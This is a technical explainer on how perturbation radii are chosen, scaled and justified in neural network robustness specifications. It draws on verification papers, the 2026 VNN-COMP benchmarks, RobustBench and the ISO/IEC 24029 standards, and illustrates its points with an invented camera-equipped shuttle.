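# Choosing and justifying perturbation radii in neural network robustness specifications

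## What a perturbation radius is and how it can be wrong

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which training tunes until the function gives good answers on a set of examples. An image classifier, for instance, takes the pixel values of a photograph and returns a label such as "stop sign". A network that is accurate on the examples may still fail on inputs that differ slightly from them. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, recounts how two groups found this problem independently. Biggio and co-workers showed that an attacker can evade a classifier by adding a computed disturbance to its input, and Szegedy and co-workers found that deep image classifiers change their answer under disturbances that a person cannot see.

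A robustness specification requires that a neural network's output stay the same, or change only a little, when the input changes by up to a stated amount. That amount is the perturbation radius, usually written ε. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that the network meets this requirement for every input within the radius, which no finite number of tests can do. The proof covers nothing outside the radius, so its usefulness depends on whether the radius matches the disturbances the network will meet. The verifier has no information about those disturbances, so it can't check whether the radius is right.

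In an invented example, a shuttle drives at 10 m/s (36 km/h) with a camera at the front. A network reads each frame as an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with red, green and blue values for each pixel (150,528 values in all), and estimates the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle. The braking software acts on that estimate. At this speed, an estimate that is 3 m too long leaves 0.3 s less time to brake. Real test problems are similar. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on a yearly contest between verifiers, describes an image classifier with the same number of input values and, separately, a network that estimates the distance to a vehicle ahead.

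### Local robustness

Local robustness is a property of a network at one input. Call the network f, the input x (one camera frame, say) and any nearby input x′. For a classifier the property is

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: label(x′) = label(x)

Here label(x) is the class with the highest score at x, and the double bars stand for a norm, which measures a change in many values as a single size. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) uses this form. For classification robustness, *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) instead requires the label throughout the region to equal the correct label from the dataset. A network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign at every x′ in the region satisfies the formula above but not Casadio and colleagues' definition. Brau and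 colleagues also note that a robustness certificate shows that an answer is stable, but not whether it is correct. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust at a stated radius.

The shuttle's network has no labels. It returns a number, and some movement in that number is harmless, so the property needs an output tolerance δ:

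for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ

For a network with several outputs, the size of the output change also needs a norm, and *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) uses the largest single change for both inputs and outputs. This form also has a variant that compares with the truth instead of f(x). Suppose the obstacle is 20 m away, the network outputs 21.5 m on the undisturbed frame, and δ is 1 m. With the comparison to f(x), a proof allows any estimate from 20.5 to 22.5 m. The estimate can be 2.5 m too long while the specification holds, because the 1.5 m error on the undisturbed frame adds to δ. Casadio and colleagues prefer comparing with f(x) because it separates accuracy from robustness during training. Anyone who does this has to limit the error on undisturbed inputs elsewhere in the argument.

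### Balls and boxes

All inputs within distance ε of an input x form a norm ball, and the norm determines which inputs the ball contains. Chen and Liu (2022), in *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, list the common choices. The L∞ norm is the largest change in any one value, so an L∞ ball allows every value to change by up to ε at once. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

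An ε defines a perturbation radius only together with its norm, and the L∞ and L2 norms behave very differently on an image with 150,528 values. If the values run from 0 to 1, the corners of an L∞ ball of radius 0.0314, where every value has moved by the full amount, lie at an L2 distance of 0.0314 × √150,528, or about 12.2. An L2 ball of radius 0.5 allows a single value to move by half its range, but if the change is spread evenly over the image, each value moves by only 0.0013.

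An input box gives each input value its own lower and upper limit. An L∞ ball is a box whose widths are all equal, and *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) uses one that runs from x − ε to x + ε in every coordinate. Unequal widths make more sense when a network reads different kinds of quantities, such as an engine's temperature and its vibration, because one number cannot sensibly bound both. Even for images, the widths rarely stay equal. *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for the specification language Vehicle, also requires the perturbed image to be valid, with every value between 0 and 1. A pixel value near full brightness can then decrease by ε but can barely increase.

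### What the verifier's answers mean

A verifier takes the network, the input and the region and returns one of three answers. "Proved" means that the property holds for every input in the region. "Violated" means that the verifier found a counterexample, a specific x′ in the region for which the property fails. "Unknown" means that it reached neither result, often because it ran out of time. The names vary between tools. A MathWorks function returns "verified", "violated" or "unproven", while competition tools print "unsat" for a proof and "sat" for a violation, because the formal problem is to find a counterexample, and "unsat" means that none exists.

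Anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network and looking at the output, but a proof has no test this simple. When two tools in the competition disagree, Ladner and colleagues accept "violated" only if the counterexample works when the organisers run it.

Tolerances in the counterexample check can effectively enlarge the radius. To allow for rounding errors, earlier editions of the competition let a counterexample exceed the specification's limits by a small fixed amount. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the problem, because a property that holds on the exact region may fail on the slightly larger one. Two tools with opposite answers could then both count as correct. The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input. A tolerance of 0.0001 per value would add 0.3% to a radius of 0.0314, but a third to a radius of 0.0003.

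An "unknown" result gives no information about the network's robustness, and it is common where the answer matters most. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) swept ε from 0.001 to 0.4 for each image and network, with a one-hour limit per query. The answers moved from proved at small radii to violated at larger ones, with many timeouts in between. The 2018 work on interval bound propagation ran an exact solver for up to ten minutes on each image. If time ran out, it tried a simplified version of the problem and counted the image as a failure only if that gave no solution either. For one small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the solver timed out on 3 of 10,000 images at ε = 0.1, 18 at 0.2 and 58 at 0.3. This convention suits safety claims because any error it introduces in certified accuracy can only understate the network's robustness.

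### Units and input scaling

An 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and a step of 1 is called a grey level, even in a colour channel. Most software rescales the values before passing them to the network. *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (2023) divides by 255 to give values from 0 to 1, and describes this as standard for the models in RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers. On that scale, the customary ε = 8/255, or 0.0314, is a change of 8 grey levels.

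Many networks then standardise the input by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. The subtraction shifts x and x′ equally, so it does not change the radius. The division scales the radius, so with a standard deviation of 0.25, a radius of 0.0314 becomes 0.1255.

| Scale of the input values | ε for a change of 8 grey levels |
|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 8 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.0314 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.0627 |
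| 0 to 1, then divided by 0.25 | 0.1255 |
| 0 to 1, then divided by 0.229 (red), 0.224 (green), 0.225 (blue) | 0.137, 0.140, 0.139 |

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) uses the three divisors in the last row for ImageNet photographs. The divisors differ by channel, so an L∞ ball in grey levels becomes a box with three different widths after scaling. The paper avoids this by making standardisation the first layer of the network, so that the perturbation is added before scaling and the reported radii refer to the original pixel values. The shuttle's engineers would benefit from doing the same, because a camera's data sheet also uses the original values.

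Someone who reads a standardised radius of 0.1255 as a radius on the 0 to 1 scale will think the proof covers 32 grey levels when it covers 8. An engineer who enters 0.0314, which is 8 grey levels on the 0 to 1 scale, into a tool that works on standardised inputs gets a proof that covers only 2.

When a report leaves out the unit of ε, the reader has to guess it. This is sometimes easy. One competition benchmark on traffic signs sets ε to 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 without stating a scale. On a 0 to 1 scale, a radius of 1 would include every possible image, so these are presumably grey levels. The unit is harder to guess in Le and Cao's work. They verify MNIST networks at ε = 0.006, 0.007 and 0.008, and networks that detect frost in images of Mars at 0.0003 to 0.0009, but state only that they "normalize the data". If the values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.007 is 1.8 grey levels. If normalising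 included division by a standard deviation of 0.3, it is about half a grey level. The average share of digits that the verifier could certify fell from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so a threefold error in the unit could change whether a network is judged robust.

The Mars radii are stranger still. On the 0 to 1 scale, 0.0009 is less than a quarter of a grey level, and on the other scales just considered it is smaller again. A ball of that size contains at most one image that an 8-bit camera can record. The proofs may be perfectly sound and still cover no disturbance that a camera could deliver. (Le and Cao's own argument concerns variation between training runs, which does not depend on the unit.)

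### Four quantities that share a symbol

Papers and engineering documents use ε for several different things.

The operational bound is the size of input change that real disturbances will not exceed in use, with a stated probability called the coverage level. It depends on the camera, the weather and anyone who might interfere with the input, not on the network.

The specified radius is the number that an engineer writes into the property and hands to the verifier.

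The critical radius is the largest radius at which a network is still robust around a given input. For a classifier, it is the distance from the input to the nearest point where the label flips. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) calls it the local robustness radius and finds it by binary search with repeated verifier queries. Every network that can give more than one answer has a critical radius because, as *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes, a large enough disturbance can always change the result. Many methods give only a certificate, which Brau and colleagues define as a radius within which the label provably stays the same. A certificate can be much smaller than the critical radius.

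The label limit is the size of change beyond which the correct answer may be different. It depends on the input and the task. If the shuttle's camera sees a grey pole at level 120 in front of a wall at level 150, raising every value on the pole by 15 and lowering every value on the wall by 15 puts both at 135. The pole is no longer visible, so there is no reason to report an obstacle at that distance. An L∞ change of 15 is enough to remove the contrast of 30 grey levels, so the label limit for that frame is at most 15.

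A sound specification puts these in order:

operational bound ≤ specified radius < label limit

and the network passes at an input if its critical radius there is at least the specified radius. The reasoning is short. Robustness at one radius implies robustness at every smaller one, so a proof at the specified radius covers everything up to the operational bound, and below the label limit the specification never requires the network to ignore a change that matters. All of this presupposes that the numbers use the same norm and the same unit.

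In a made-up example, the operational bound is 5 grey levels, the specified radius is 6, and the label limit at the pole frame is 15. A network with a critical radius of 9 at that frame passes. If its critical radius at another frame is 5.5, it fails there because of the one-level margin the engineer added, although it withstands everything within the operational bound. At dusk the same pole may differ from the wall by only 8 grey levels. The label limit is then at most 4, which is below the operational bound, so no radius satisfies the ordering. More training cannot fix this, so the engineers need a better camera or a second sensor, or they must keep the shuttle in the depot at dusk.

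The most tempting mistake is to treat the critical radius as the specified one, because a verifier can compute it and nobody has to study the road. But the critical radius describes only one network. Le and Cao trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed, the number that starts the training procedure's random choices. Their accuracies were almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but the share of inputs certified robust at ε = 0.007 averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. An engineer who took the requirement from the network would write a different one after each training run, and every network would meet its own requirement. A critical radius can also be too large. If a network wrongly keeps reporting a pole after the pole can no longer be distinguished from the wall, its critical radius is above the label limit.

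### Too small, too large, wrong shape

If the radius is below the operational bound, the proof is valid but covers too few inputs. If the shuttle's sensor noise reaches 5 grey levels and the specification covers 2, the verifier may return "proved" for every frame in the test set while frames with ordinary noise lie outside every proved region. The results also look better than they would with an adequate radius, because smaller regions are easier to prove. The verifier's output doesn't show the error, so finding it requires comparing the radius with measurements from the road.

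An excessive radius is noticed sooner because it causes a failure, but engineers can easily misread that failure. Afzal, Gupta and Akshay (2025) describe counterexamples that violate the written specification but that an expert in the field would not regard as genuine, and they criticise verification work for seldom checking for them. Casadio and colleagues raise a related problem in training. Some images are uncertain, so a small change should ideally alter the class, and forcing one label on the whole region around many such images can reduce accuracy considerably. For the shuttle, suppose that two frames, one with an obstacle at 20 m and one at 23 m, lie within ε of each other, and δ is 1 m. The specification requires the two estimates to be within 1 m of each other, but the true distances are 3 m apart. The two errors must then add up to at least 2 m, so a network can satisfy the specification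 only by being wrong by 1 m or more on at least one frame. A radius below the label limit can still be needlessly large and lead engineers to reject a usable network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which verifies small parts of networks, describes a similar trade-off, in which too small a neighbourhood gives trivial results and too large a one includes unrealistic inputs.

Some disturbances don't match a norm ball of any radius. If a passing cloud lowers every value in the shuttle's image by 20 grey levels, the change has an L∞ size of 0.078 on the 0 to 1 scale and an L2 size of about 30. If a single pixel fails and goes from white to black, the L∞ size is 1, the largest possible, and the L2 size is 1.7. The two norms therefore rank these changes in opposite order. An L∞ ball that covers both contains every possible image. One that covers only the cloud also contains every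 pattern in which the 150,528 values move up or down by 20 levels independently. No cloud produces those patterns, so finding a counterexample among them doesn't show whether the network fails under a cloud. Ladner and colleagues record a similar mismatch in a benchmark on electric power grids, whose proposers concede that their disturbance of the loads "does not exactly match physical laws".

Chen and Liu mention rotation, shifts of an object and colour changes as alternatives to adding a bounded change to each value. The radius can then apply to a quantity with a physical meaning and only a few dimensions, such as the angle or the brightness. The competition's obstacle-distance benchmark goes further by placing a second network, trained to generate road images, in front of the one that predicts distance. The combined network has five inputs: the intended distance and four numbers that control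 the surroundings. The specification sets a small range for each input and requires the predicted distance to stay within a slightly larger range around the intended one. The region then consists of plausible pictures of a vehicle at roughly the right distance, but only those the second network can generate, so a proof over it leaves out any real scene that this network never learned to produce.

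## How papers and competitions have set their radii

Researchers who need a perturbation radius usually take one from an earlier paper. With pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, the customary L∞ radius is 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Early papers gave reasons for their radii, mostly about whether a person would still recognise the image, but later papers often reused the radii without repeating the reasons.

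### Where 0.25, 0.3 and 8/255 came from

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reasoned from the precision of the input. An 8-bit image discards differences smaller than 1/255 of its range. They argued that if the classes are well separated, a classifier should assign the same class to two inputs whose differences are all too small for the sensor or storage format to keep. In their best-known demonstration, changing an ImageNet photograph by ε = 0.007 changes the label GoogLeNet gives it. They tie this number to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet has converted the pixels to real numbers. That fits a scale from −1 to 1, where one grey level is 0.0078, but not a scale from 0 to 1.

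Such a small change can matter because its effects add up over the image. A unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If an attacker moves each of n inputs by ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights. With m = 0.01 and ε of one grey level (0.0039), the sum grows by 0.12 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and by 5.9 for the shuttle's image, which has 150,528. The calculation is exact only for a linear model, and larger networks often have smaller weights, but it is a reason to doubt that a radius customary for small images is suitable for large ones.

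For MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used a much larger radius, 0.25, and gave a different reason. Nearly every MNIST pixel is close to 0 (blank paper) or 1 (ink), so they expect a classifier to cope with a range of width 0.5, or 0.25 in each direction. They add that people read the altered digits without difficulty, but a shallow classifier got 99.9% of them wrong and a stronger network 89.4%. They thus argue that 0.25 lies below the label limit, but don't discuss how much scanned digits vary in practice. For CIFAR-10 they report a result at 0.1, on data rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5, and give no reason for that radius.

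Two years later, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, explained the ε in this attack without reference to the sensor, describing it as small enough to be undetectable. That description fits a change of one grey level in a photograph, but not a change of 0.25 on MNIST, which is 64 grey levels and easy to see.

The radii that lasted are 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 (8 grey levels) for CIFAR-10, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They wanted the set of allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity between images. They took the L∞ ball from earlier work and left better notions of similarity to future research. The main text gives no argument for either radius.

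"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" used projected gradient descent (PGD), and the method's success probably explains why others copied the paper's radii. PGD searches a norm ball for a damaging input. It starts at a random point in the ball, moves every input value by a small step in the direction that increases the network's error, pulls any value that has left the ball back to the edge, and repeats. Madry et al. used 40 steps of 0.01 for MNIST and, in training on CIFAR-10, 7 steps of 2 grey levels. Both are enough to reach the edge of the ball from its centre. They trained networks on the inputs that PGD found and invited other researchers to break them. Against the strongest attacks they tried, the MNIST network kept an accuracy of 89.3% at a radius of 0.3, and the CIFAR-10 network 45.8% at 8/255. Researchers with a new attack or defence could then try to beat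 these scores, but the comparison was only meaningful at the same radius.

The MNIST value is also close to a limit of the training method. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes retraining the MNIST network at radii from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. Training failed above 0.3, which the paper calls understandable because such large distortions are clearly visible. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) puts the limit of standard adversarial training at about 0.35 and proposes different starting weights to train at larger radii. If starting weights affect this limit, it depends partly on the training procedure and not only on what people can see.

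No training method can make an accurate MNIST classifier robust at ε above 0.5, because an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey. Mądry and colleagues make this point about an earlier report of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. Below 0.5, MNIST is unusually easy to defend. At ε = 0.3, an ink pixel (value 1) stays at or above 0.7 and a paper pixel (value 0) stays at or below 0.3, so rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 restores the original digit.

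Photographs have no such gap. On the shuttle's images, 0.3 is about 76 grey levels, enough to erase edges with contrast up to 153. The CIFAR-10 value of 8 grey levels can erase edges with contrast up to 16. That is too small to erase the 30-level difference between the pole and its wall in daylight, but large enough to erase the 8-level difference at dusk.

### Reuse in leaderboards

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted the customary radii as rules for its leaderboards, which rank image classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under a standard set of attacks. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes), the radii are 8/255 in the L∞ norm and 0.5 in the L2 norm. For ImageNet, the L∞ radius is 4/255. Croce and colleagues write that they rely on thresholds "established in the literature", which researchers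 chose so that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball.

Keeping the true label is a reasonable aim, but many radii besides 8/255 do that, and the paper that made 8/255 customary gives no argument for it in its main text. The L∞ radius of 8/255 and the L2 radius of 0.5 also allow different amounts of change. Moving every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 grey levels gives an L2 size of 1.74, more than three times 0.5.

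There is good reason for a leaderboard to use one radius, whatever its origin. The more than 120 evaluations on RobustBench would not have been comparable if each had used its own. But a fixed radius also influences how researchers train networks. Croce and colleagues test networks on the same kind of change that the developers used in training, so a researcher who wants a high place has an incentive to train at 8/255. The resulting robustness can be narrow. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues held up well at its training radius of 0.3, but its accuracy fell sharply just beyond it. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient.

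The history of the smaller value 2/255, common in work on proofs, is less clear. None of the early papers uses it as the main radius. Ladner and colleagues report certified accuracy at both 2/255 and 8/255 in their competition report but give no reason for either choice. One practical attraction of 2/255 is that verifiers can prove far more at that radius (see the figures below).

### The reasons that recent verification papers give

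*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* gives an unusually open account of its radii. It uses a verifier to prove that the output of a circuit, a small part of a network that reproduces the behaviour of the whole, stays close to the full network's output throughout a norm ball. The main experiments use radii in line with the verification competition. According to an appendix, the values come from ranges common in earlier work or were "empirically selected to balance circuit size and robustness".

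In a 31-neuron MNIST network, the researchers compared circuits found with a verifier against circuits found by testing sample inputs.

| ε | Sample-tested circuits that are robust | Average size of the verified circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 46.0% | 14.5 neurons |
| 0.010 | 19.2% | 15.8 neurons |
| 0.050 | 0.0% | 28.8 neurons |

The main results use ε = 0.01. At 0.05 the verified circuit is nearly the whole network, so it explains little, and at 0.005 the sample-tested circuits look much better. The choice of 0.01 is fair for the paper's purpose because the verified circuits were robust in every case at every radius, while the sample-tested ones always fell short. The size of the gap does depend on ε, which the paper shows by reporting the whole sweep.

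The same appendix justifies the output tolerance more carefully than the radius. For a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, the researchers set δ to 0.92, the network's typical error, because a circuit that differed from the network by more than that would be of little use. The appendix gives no comparable argument for the same network's radius of 0.005.

Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *VNN*, use a different range of radii for each dataset because, they write, the range depends on how robust each network is. They set many of the weights in trained networks to zero, which makes the networks easier to verify. They test on MNIST and two medical tasks: detecting epileptic seizures from scalp electrodes and irregular heartbeats from chest electrodes. The largest radii are 0.1 for MNIST, 0.01 for seizures and 0.2 for heartbeats, with no voltages given for the medical tasks.

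Testing a range of radii works well for comparing networks. At ε = 0.02, one verifier proved 68.5% of the test digits robust for a small original network and 85.5% for its modified version. At 0.07, the shares were 0.5% and 9.5%. The two networks would presumably have looked nearly equal if the range had stopped at 0.001, and both would have failed if it had begun at 0.5. The range has to include the radii where the results differ, which depend on the networks.

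As a safety requirement the same rule would be circular. Like a requirement copied from the critical radius, it would be one that every network meets, however fragile. The heartbeat radius is 20 times the seizure radius, but nothing in the rule connects that ratio to the noise on a chest electrode or a scalp electrode. Baninajjar and colleagues trained a separate network for each of 23 seizure patients. If someone applied the rule to each network in turn, the patient with the most fragile network would get the weakest requirement. (Baninajjar and colleagues don't do this. They use one range per dataset and don't present it as a safety limit.)

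Fixing the radius before examining the network keeps it from being chosen to produce a favorable result, so verification can turn out well or badly. For example, if electrode noise stays below 10 microvolts, the radius is at least 10 microvolts, converted to the network's input scale.

### How the 2026 competition benchmarks got their radii

In the yearly verification competition, the people who propose a benchmark also choose its radii. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) defines a test instance as a network, a specification and a time limit. The 2026 rules keep that definition and limit the total time per benchmark to six hours, but they do not require proposers to explain where a radius comes from. The competition grew from 25 benchmarks in 2025 to 30 in 2026, with 3,618 instances. The table shows how proposers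 handled the radius in six of these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What may change | Radius | How the proposers set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid (ml4acopf) | Electrical loads | Adjusted scale | Tested whether a simple attack succeeds |
| Vision transformers (ViT) | Every value of a CIFAR-10 image | 1/255 | Fixed it, then removed easy images |
| Traffic signs | Every pixel value | 1, 3, 5, 10, 15 | Fixed a ladder of values |
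| Remaining useful life (Collins) | 2 to 16 sensor readings | 5% to 40% | Varied it within a range |
| Indoor camera (MetaRoom) | Camera position or angle | For example 0.00001 m, 0.00025° | Chose "tiny" movements |
| Certified training | Every value of an image | 1/255, 2/255, 8/255 | Used the radius from training |

The power-grid benchmark uses a network that predicts how much each generator should produce for a given demand. The verifier has to prove that small changes in demand don't make the prediction break the grid's limits by more than a threshold. The proposers adjusted both the size of the change and the threshold by checking whether PGD easily found a violation. Suppose PGD finds a change in loads of at most 1% for which the prediction overloads a line by 3%. Raising the threshold to 4% creates a property that PGD can't easily violate and that is interesting to verify. But this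 doesn't establish that the line can carry a 4% overload, which only someone who knows the line can judge.

For the vision transformers (a type of image network built from attention layers), the proposers kept the radius at 1/255 and selected the images instead. They removed every image on which PGD found a counterexample, with 100 steps and 1,000 random starts, and every image that a fast basic verifier could already prove. From the rest they drew 100 for each network. A tool's success rate on such a set says very little about the network, as two invented networks show, each tested on 1,000 images:

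| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Removed because the attack succeeds | 300 | 900 |
| Removed because the proof is easy | 500 | 50 |
| Left in the benchmark | 200 | 50 |
| Proved by the tool among those left | 40 (20%) | 40 (80%) |
| Proved among all 1,000 images | 540 (54%) | 90 (9%) |

Network B looks four times better on the benchmark but is six times worse overall. The proposers also point out that, without the attackable images, the set is of little use for catching a verifier that wrongly answers "proved". The same team's CIFAR-100 benchmark therefore keeps some instances with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total.

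The traffic-sign benchmark has 45 instances, which combine three networks, three random images for each network and five radii. Testing several radii brackets the critical radius for each image. If a tool proves robustness at 5 and finds a counterexample at 10, the critical radius lies between them. However, three images are far too few to characterise a network, and the six-hour limit on the whole benchmark left at most 480 seconds per instance. Shade, faded colours and changes of perspective also make the photographs difficult, and an independent change of up to 15 grey levels in every pixel is a poor model of any of these.

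Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, proposed the remaining-useful-life benchmark with certification in mind. Its networks read a window of sensor data from a mechanical component and estimate how long the component will last. Each robustness property lets 2 to 16 of the several hundred readings vary by 5% to 40%. This is closer to a real fault than the usual norm ball, because a loose connector affects only a few readings. But the percentages form a sweep, and a script picks the starting points at random from test data. An engineer also needs to know what each percentage is a percentage of. For a 600 °C reading from a sensor with a range of 0 to 1,000 °C, 5% of the reading is 30 °C and 5% of the range is 50 °C.

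MetaRoom's radius is a physical camera movement, which makes it easy to compare with a real installation. The benchmark's networks recognise 20 kinds of indoor object, and the verifier must show that the label stays the same when the camera moves slightly. The benchmark proposal gives 0.00001 m (a hundredth of a millimetre) and 0.00025 degrees as example movements.

If the shuttle's camera sits on a bracket 100 mm wide and assembly leaves a 0.1 mm gap under one edge, the camera tilts by 0.1/100 radians, or 0.057 degrees, which is about 230 times the benchmark's rotation. The gap is also ten times the benchmark's translation of 0.01 mm, a distance the shuttle travels in a microsecond at 10 m/s. If a picture 56 pixels wide, as in MetaRoom, covers a field of view of 60 degrees, the benchmark's rotation amounts to about 1/4,300 of a pixel. No mechanic could mount a camera that precisely, so a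 proof at this radius would leave out almost every installed camera.

The radii are probably so small because the proposers turn each camera movement into a box of independent pixel ranges. They project the room from many points into an image, move the virtual camera through its range, and record the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes. These limits define the input box given to the verifier. The camera's movement is a single number, but the box lets 5,376 values vary independently, so it contains many images that no camera position produces. Pixels on the edge between a dark and a bright surface change quickly as the camera moves, so the box soon becomes too large to prove anything about.

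Other benchmarks don't use a radius. One, on safety certificates for controllers, requires a property to hold over the entire bounded state space. Another, safeNLP, uses boxes drawn around rewordings of the same sentence. An older one, for an image network, varies how many pixel values may change, from one to all 150,528.

### How much verifiers can prove in 2026

The certified-training benchmark shows what can currently be proved at the customary radii. Its proposer trained six image classifiers with a recent method designed to make proofs easier. He then ran α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet contains 64 by 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes. The wide networks have more units per layer.

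| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

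Increasing the radius from 2 to 8 grey levels cuts the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 almost in half. Ordinary accuracy also falls by about 26 percentage points, because training for a larger radius makes the network worse on unaltered images. At 8/255 there are so few timeouts that a perfect verifier could add little more than one point to certified accuracy, so it is limited mainly by the networks. At 2/255 the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one. But if every timeout turned out to be robust, it would reach 74.6% against 72.6%, so the table doesn't show which of the two is more robust.

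Attack-based scores are much higher than certified ones. The leading RobustBench entry in 2021 had 66.56% accuracy at 8/255 and 92.23% without perturbation. The 66.56% figure counts images on which the attacks failed, so it is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, whereas certified accuracy is a lower limit. The networks also differ, since the RobustBench entry didn't have to be easy to verify.

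These figures give specification writers a reason to choose a small radius. At 8/255, even a classifier for ten classes of tiny images can be proved robust on only about a third of its inputs, while the result at 2/255 looks respectable in a report. But choosing the lower radius doesn't reduce the noise in the shuttle's camera, which has an operational bound of 5 grey levels and so needs a proof at a larger radius than 2/255.

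### Why contests tune for difficulty

A competition between verifiers needs problems on which their results differ. Each correct answer scores 10 points, "unknown" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses 150. If the radius is so small that every tool finds a proof, or so large that every tool finds a counterexample, all of them score 10 points and the instance doesn't help rank them. The useful radii lie in between, where some tools run out of time.

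SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier, was entered in 2026 partly to measure how easy the benchmarks are. It runs an attack, then a standard method for bounding the network's outputs, and stops. Its developer suggests that if it solves almost all of a benchmark, the benchmark has become too easy to be of much use. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, against 3,164 for α,β-CROWN, so nearly half the instances did little to separate a basic tool from the best one. The proposer of the certified-training benchmark avoided this by sorting the images by how long α,β-CROWN had needed and drawing 10 for each network, 6 of which had taken more than 100 seconds or had timed out.

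So tuning the radius or the selection for difficulty is right when the aim is to rank tools. It is no guide to the disturbances a network will face in operation, because difficulty depends on things unrelated to them. For example, another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites an existing network into a larger one that computes exactly the same function but is harder to verify. The property, the radius and the network's true robustness stay the same.

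Difficulty also changes over time. As verifiers improve, proposers need larger radii, larger networks or harder images to keep the competition challenging, but camera noise doesn't depend on how good verifiers are. An engineer who justifies a radius of 1/255 by pointing to the competition has shown only that the problem was a suitable challenge for verifiers in 2026. The organisers themselves describe the aim as an objective comparison of methods' scalability and speed.

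### Numerical tolerance and the edge of the region

The competition's old tolerance on the input could produce contradictory answers. For example, suppose a network with one input computes f(x) = 100x, and the property is that the output stays below 0.105 for every x within 0.001 of 0. The largest output in that region is 0.1, so a correct verifier answers "proved". With an input tolerance of 0.0001, another tool may submit x = 0.0011, where the output is 0.11, and answer "violated", because that point is outside the original region but within the tolerance.

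The 2026 rules removed the tolerance on the input but kept one on the output. The organisers run the network on the submitted input in a fixed software environment. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that answered "proved" is wrong. If the output only violates the property within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the input still gets its points, but the organisers don't count the result against other tools. They keep this tolerance because rounding can make two programs calculate slightly different outputs for the same network and input. Ladner and colleagues concede that the rule is a compromise. The reference run also rounds numbers, so an input very close to the boundary could still get a different verdict on other software.

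Rounding the radius itself can cause a related problem. The fraction 8/255 is 0.031372…, so a file that contains 0.0313 describes a slightly smaller ball. An 8-bit camera records whole grey levels, so for recorded images a proof at 0.0313 covers changes of up to 7 levels but not 8. Rounding up to 0.0314 keeps the eighth level and adds no other recorded images, since the next possible change is 9 levels, or 0.0353.

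## What standards and assessment guidance ask of the person who sets the radius

The verification competition lets proposers choose a radius without giving a reason. An assessor deciding whether the shuttle may carry passengers needs one, and will probably look for it in a standard. The closest match is ISO/IEC 24029, a series on neural network robustness from two international standards bodies. It consists of a technical report that gives an overview (ISO, 2021), a standard on formal methods, which use mathematical proof (ISO, 2023), and a draft on statistical methods (ISO, 2025).

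No freely available clause in the series sets a perturbation size or gives a method for deriving one. The developer chooses the size, and the texts mostly set rules for what the developer documents.

In ISO's standards, "shall" marks a requirement, which an organisation must meet to claim conformity, and "should" marks a recommendation. An assessor can fail a file that does not meet a requirement, but can only ask for an explanation if it does not follow a recommendation.

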